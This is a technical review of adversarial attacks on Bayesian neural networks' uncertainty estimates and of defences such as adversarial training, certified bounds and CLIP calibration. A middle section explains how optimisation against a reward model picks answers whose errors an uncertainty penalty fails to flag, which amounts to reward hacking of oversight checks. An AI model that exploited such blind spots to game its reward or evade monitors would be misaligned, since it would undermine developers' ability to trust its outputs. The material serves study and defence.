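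Arce and colleagues say routine checks wouldn't detect the false report, but that seems overstated. The eleven wine measurements in their appendix have a combined length of only about 0.75, so the changes are nearly as large as the measurements themselves.

For comparison, they built a one-step attack modelled on FGSM, which estimates the gradient of $J$ once and moves every feature by $\epsilon$ against the gradient's sign. On the wine network, it needed a larger $\epsilon$ than the iterative attack to reach the same target, and its results were less stable. A full step can also overshoot the target, since the attacker wants a particular value rather than the highest one.

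The attacks often worked with partial knowledge. On the wine data, attackers who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as those who knew it. Attackers did worst when they knew only the seven least predictive measurements. But in a simulated linear regression, attackers who had different training data and assumed a different prior never raised the variance, however large or small the change.

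Their classification experiment used MNIST digits and notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. They used variational inference to train a small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, on the digits. On clean images its entropy was low for digits and high for letters. The attacker tried to reverse this by pulling each digit's class probabilities towards one tenth and each letter's towards certainty.

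A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.5 was enough to remove nearly all the difference between the two groups. It also sharply reduced accuracy at every threshold when the system kept only its most certain answers from a mixture of digits and letters. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this length is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.018, far less than the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed. The network was tiny, so its fragility is only weak evidence about larger networks.

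Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. The probit approximation from the linear classifier suggests a possible reason. To make a digit look doubtful, the attacker only has to bring the mean logit to zero, however much the sampled networks disagree. To make a letter look certain, the attacker has to move the mean logit further from zero when the networks disagree more. For a probability of 0.95, the mean logit must reach about 3.1 if its variance is 0.25, but about 9.7 if the variance is 25. Wide disagreement far from the data therefore gives some protection against attacks that make an input look certain, but none against attacks that make it look doubtful.

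### Systems that optimise against their own uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can face the same pressure without an attacker if the system itself searches for inputs or outputs that score well. *Neural uncertainty estimation for alignment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, raises this concern about a hypothetical AI model that rates how good a situation is by human standards. The post discusses what the error bars on the rating should be. A system that looks for the highest-rated situation will tend to find ones that the model has overrated, and the error bars are meant to show that those ratings are unreliable.

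Such error bars need what the post calls "robustness to search". According to the post, every known method probably lacks it, because adversarial examples should exist for the uncertainty as well as for the rating. The problem should be worst when the uncertainty and the rating are the same number, as with softmax confidence, because searching for a good output then also means searching for high confidence.

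In practice a system might choose the $x$ with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x) - \lambda\,u(x)$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $u$ its uncertainty and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and that two worthless answers have estimated rewards of 3 and 2. The networks disagree about the first, so its uncertainty is 2, but they agree about the second, whose uncertainty is 0.1. The penalised scores are 1 and 1.9, and the system picks the second answer. The penalty has removed the error that the networks disagreed about and left the one they share.

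Developers of language models already use penalties of this kind. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. Past a certain point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. *Mitigating reward overoptimization via lightweight uncertainty estimation* (2024) describes the common remedy of training several reward models and penalising answers on which they disagree. In *Bayesian reward models for LLM alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues instead propose a Bayesian reward model, which should be more uncertain about answers further from its training data.

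The remedy depends on the uncertainty being high where the reward model is wrong. Gleave (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found only a weak correlation between an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty and its errors. Gleave suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained language model.

The image experiments support the concern only by analogy, because training a language model doesn't adjust its answers pixel by pixel along a gradient. But they suggest the amount of optimisation matters. Uncertainty was still useful after one FGSM step on the loss and mostly useless after 40 PGD steps, even though neither attack targeted uncertainty. A penalty could likewise help under light optimisation and fail under heavy optimisation. The search also doesn't have to use gradients. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised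 Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* used only a grid of queries to find nonsense images about which dropout was confident.

According to the Alignment Forum post, one way to avoid the problem is to generate plausible outputs directly instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. A system could also use a model of normal behaviour to stay within the range where its estimates are valid. The post warns that this is costly and can fail if the system's abilities extend to new situations faster than those of the model meant to restrain it.

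## Training Bayesian networks to resist attack

Since averaging over weights doesn't by itself protect a network, several groups have trained Bayesian networks on attacked images. The technique, adversarial training, comes from work on ordinary networks. At every training step, the program attacks the current batch of images and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked versions correctly.

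### One-step and repeated attacks during training

FGSM is fast enough to run at every training step, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it this way in 2014. Their objective mixes the loss on the clean image with the loss on the attacked one:

$$\tilde L = \alpha\,L(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\, y\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and recomputed the perturbations as the weights changed. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, this training cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent and slightly improved its accuracy on clean digits. A network trained instead with random changes of $\pm 0.25$ per pixel still misclassified 86.2 percent of FGSM examples.

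The trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4 percent, so a confidence threshold would still have accepted many of them. FGSM examples made on the original network fooled the trained one 19.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than examples made on the trained network itself. This suggests that the trained network's own gradient had become a poor way to find inputs that fool it.

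Training against one step requires a low loss only at the single point that FGSM reaches, which the network can achieve by gradient masking instead of becoming robust. This would explain the strong curvature that Qin and colleagues measured after one-step training. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training gradient doesn't account for how the perturbation changes with the weights. This omission is harmless if the perturbation is the worst one within the limit, but an FGSM perturbation may be far from the worst.

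Mądry and colleagues therefore trained against PGD. Feng and colleagues consider adversarial training the only defence to have remained effective over time among those tested by attack at the usual limits.

### Adv-BNN

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with Bayes by Backprop. They kept the variational objective but replaced each training image with its worst version within the limit:

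$$\max_q\; \sum_i \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i', w)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

Each training step runs PGD on a batch, draws new weights, and updates the mean and spread of every weight using the attacked images. In practice, the divergence term is multiplied by a factor of at most 1, because the full term can be too strong for a large network or a small data set.

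Liu and colleagues found that a Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one. With adversarial training, the Bayesian network reached 45.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 0.035, compared with 31.1 percent for an ordinary adversarially trained network. On STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs, the accuracies were 37.6 and 27.4 percent.

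Their attack drew one weight setting per step, assuming the noise would cancel over many steps. The noise may not cancel when each step uses only the gradient's sign. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss at a rate of 5 in 30 percent of the sampled networks and lowers it at a rate of 1 in the other 70 percent. The average rate is $+0.8$, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but an attack with one draw per step darkens it 70 percent of the time.

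Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, averaged the gradients over several draws before each step. He also retuned the ordinary network and retrained the Bayesian one against the averaged attack. The table gives accuracy on STL-10 in percent. The ordinary network has no random weights, so one attack is enough.

| Network | Clean | Limit 0.035, one draw | Limit 0.035, averaged | Limit 0.07, one draw | Limit 0.07, averaged |
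|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

The averaged attack removed Adv-BNN's advantage at the smaller limit and put it behind at the larger one. Retraining restored a small lead, which Zimmermann concedes may come from the choice of training settings. The original Adv-BNN still roughly matched the ordinary network at 0.035 with clean accuracy six points higher, which is the best remaining argument for it. Even these figures may be too favourable, because Zimmermann averaged the separate loss gradients instead of attacking the loss of the averaged prediction. He tested only STL-10, citing problems in the published code for the other data sets.

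### Keeping the sampled networks different

Adv-BNN draws all its networks from around one peak of the posterior, so they may share weaknesses. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, call this mode collapse. They instead train $n$ networks in parallel with Stein variational gradient descent, which updates the weights $\theta_i$ of network $i$ by

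$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j} L(\theta_j) - \frac{\gamma}{n}\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $k$ is a similarity score that shrinks as two networks' weights move apart. The first term lowers the loss on attacked images, and the second pushes similar networks apart with a strength set by the constant $\gamma$.

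Doan and colleagues add a penalty on the difference in information gain between the clean and the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda\,\big|I(x) - I(x_{\text{adv}})\big|$$

The information gain $I$ is the same quantity as epistemic uncertainty. They report robustness improvements of up to 20 percent over ordinary adversarial training and Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.035. Their attack also averages the loss gradients, so a stronger attack might reduce the improvement.

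They also prove that reducing the penalty brings the error on attacked images closer to the error on clean ones, if the two kinds of image have similar enough distributions. The penalty alone can't ensure this, because if every network confidently gives the right class for the clean image and the same wrong class for the attacked one, $I$ is zero for both and there is no penalty. Only the loss term discourages such mistakes.

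The penalty also makes attacks harder to detect. If it succeeds completely, attacks don't change epistemic uncertainty, so uncertainty can't be used to detect those that still change the prediction. The penalty is a reasonable choice for a system that must always answer, but a poor one for a system that rejects uncertain inputs.

### Certified bounds

A network trained against one attack may still fail against another. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, avoid relying on an attack by training with a mathematical bound. For each weight setting, they replace the usual probability of the correct class with

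$$\lambda\,p(y \mid x, w) + (1-\lambda)\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} p(y \mid x', w)$$

Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a deep network. PGD can only overestimate it, because worse perturbations may exist. Wicker and colleagues underestimate it instead, using interval bound propagation:

1. Replace each pixel with the range of values the attacker can give it.
2. Compute the range of each unit in the next layer. If the inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, the outputs of a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute weights.
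3. Apply the nonlinear function to both ends of each range, and continue through the remaining layers.
4. Take the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest logit, no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction.

For the logistic regression with three features and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the range of the logit is $0.6 \pm 0.875$, and FGSM reached its lower end, $-0.275$. In deeper networks the ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation ignores that the units depend on the same pixels. The method can therefore fail to certify a safe image.

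Wicker and colleagues applied this to HMC, Bayes by Backprop and three other approximations. They certified accuracies of up to 75 percent on MNIST and 73 percent on FashionMNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.1, and up to 50 percent on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. These limits are a third of the usual one for MNIST and an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. The certificate covers the average of a fixed set of sampled networks, so drawing new weights for each prediction would weaken the guarantee.

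The mistakes Feng and colleagues found in Wicker and colleagues' attack code don't affect these bounds, because the bounds involve no attack. An HMC network whose accuracy on FashionMNIST falls to about 6 percent at a limit of 0.1 can't have a valid certificate of 73 percent at that limit.

### Whether the result still needs to be Bayesian

Feng and colleagues object that none of these methods approximates the posterior of the original model. Adv-BNN and the method of Doan and colleagues replace the training data with attacked images, and Wicker and colleagues change the objective. Feng and colleagues say this last method only looks like approximate Bayesian inference.

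Wicker and colleagues present their training as ordinary inference with a different likelihood, but the new likelihood isn't a proper probability. In the three-feature example, the lowest probability the attacker can force is 0.43 for class $+1$ and 0.19 for class $-1$. These add up to 0.62 instead of 1 because a different perturbation is worst for each class.

Generalised Bayesian inference permits such changes because it weights each setting by the prior times $e^{-\text{loss}}$, for any loss the user chooses. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses an adversarial loss to define "adversarially robust posteriors". It derives guarantees for their error on new data, but only for linear regression.

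An earlier method, *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018), has a more basic inconsistency. It alternates between sampling weights that lower the loss on attacked data and sampling attacked data that raise the loss for those weights. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that no joint distribution over weights and data has both sampling rules as its conditional distributions, so the procedure has no posterior to converge to. It may still produce useful networks.

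The objection matters little to a user who only wants correct answers under attack, since even HMC, which approximates the original posterior better than the other methods, failed under PGD. It matters more to someone who uses the uncertainty estimates, because these no longer measure what the original data left undetermined and need separate testing under attack. If an adversarially trained Bayesian network is robust, only a comparison with an equally well-tuned ordinary network can show whether the random weights contributed.

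### Treating the attacker as uncertain

The unified framework comes from Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, who also developed the attacks that steer a whole prediction. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs, $p(x' \mid x, w)$, and average the likelihood over it:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, w)}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]$$

If the attack doesn't depend on the label, these probabilities add up to one and define a proper posterior. But in practice, one of the simulated attackers is a neural network that takes the label as an input, so the probabilities again need not add up to one. Conventional adversarial training is the limiting case in which the worst attack is certain and there is only one setting of the weights.

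Several training schemes were tested on small convolutional MNIST networks with mean-field inference. The simplest trains on images altered by one gradient step plus Gaussian noise, either alone or mixed equally with clean images. The "mixture" scheme adds only noise to 40 percent of the images and alters the rest with one gradient step on one of three losses. In the "learned" scheme, a second network generates the perturbations. Two other methods, called purification, leave training unchanged. At test time, they compare the input with stored training images, estimate which clean image it came from, and average the predictions accordingly.

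The attacks could move each image a Euclidean distance of at most 2, so their steps followed the gradient itself instead of its sign. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this limit allows a typical change of 0.07 per pixel. PGD took 50 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which gives the average negative log-probability of the correct class under PGD.

| Defence | Clean | One step | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack | Log-loss, PGD |
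|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 | 53 | 89 | 16.3 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 | 60 | 79 | 14.9 |
| One noisy step, attacked images only | 84 | 72 | 58 | 73 | 83 | 5.6 |
| One noisy step, half clean | 96 | 81 | 67 | 84 | 93 | 3.6 |
| Mixture | 97 | 86 | 70 | 87 | 94 | 2.9 |
| Learned, half clean | 96 | 81 | 60 | 83 | 93 | 4.6 |
| Purification, better version | 89 | 83 | 81 | 84 | 88 | 4.1 |

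The conventional network was trained on one-step attacks, and its accuracy fell from 44 percent against one step to 14 percent against 50 steps. Adding noise to the attacked images raised the 50-step accuracy to 67 percent. The paper attributes this improvement to the random attacker. But the conventional network performed poorly even on clean digits, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained on multi-step attacks, which is the usual standard.

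PGD+ looks weaker than PGD here because its second stage apparently raises the entropy, whereas Feng and colleagues used that stage to lower it. Raising the entropy moves an image back towards the class boundary, where some predictions become correct again. These PGD+ figures therefore don't measure resistance to confident errors.

The log-loss suggests that such errors persisted. Under PGD the mixture network was right 70 percent of the time, and a correct prediction among ten classes has a log-loss of at most 2.3. Given the overall average, the other 30 percent must have averaged at least 4.2, so the network typically gave the correct class a probability of 1.5 percent or less in those cases.

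In a selective prediction test, the attacker made digits look uncertain and clothing look certain, and the system rejected the more uncertain half of the images. The mixture and learned schemes kept the highest accuracy at every attack strength. Mixture training took about twice as long per batch as standard training. Purification had the highest accuracy under PGD but took about 2.5 seconds per image instead of 1.6 milliseconds.

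### Restoring the entropy of CLIP

Repeated attacks also lower the uncertainty of large models that aren't Bayesian. OpenAI's CLIP converts images and text into vectors and classifies an image by finding the most similar caption, such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can use classes it wasn't specifically trained on. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 data sets with a limit of only 1/255 in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, first released in December 2025. Under PGD and two other strong attacks of 100 steps each, accuracy and entropy fell on most of the data sets.

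To counter this, Lu and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder on attacked images with a penalty on changes in uncertainty. They treat the logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The ratios between its parameters give the class probabilities, and their sum measures how much evidence supports the prediction. The penalty is the KL divergence between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and the clean image, so it covers changes in both the class probabilities and the amount of evidence. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the 16 data sets without an attack, under PGD and under the AutoAttack collection.

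| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacked images, no penalty | 43.8 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
| Attacked images, with the penalty | 54.2 | 32.2 | 30.6 |

The penalty recovered about half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and raised accuracy under attack by about two points. Entropy also fell less under attack, and under AutoAttack at 2/255 the uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better than in the competing methods. On two specialised data sets, however, the penalty lowered accuracy under PGD, from 11.9 to 3.0 percent on satellite images and from 46.9 to 30.4 percent on pathology images. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that CLIP handles such images poorly before the attack, which leaves little reliable structure for the penalty to preserve.
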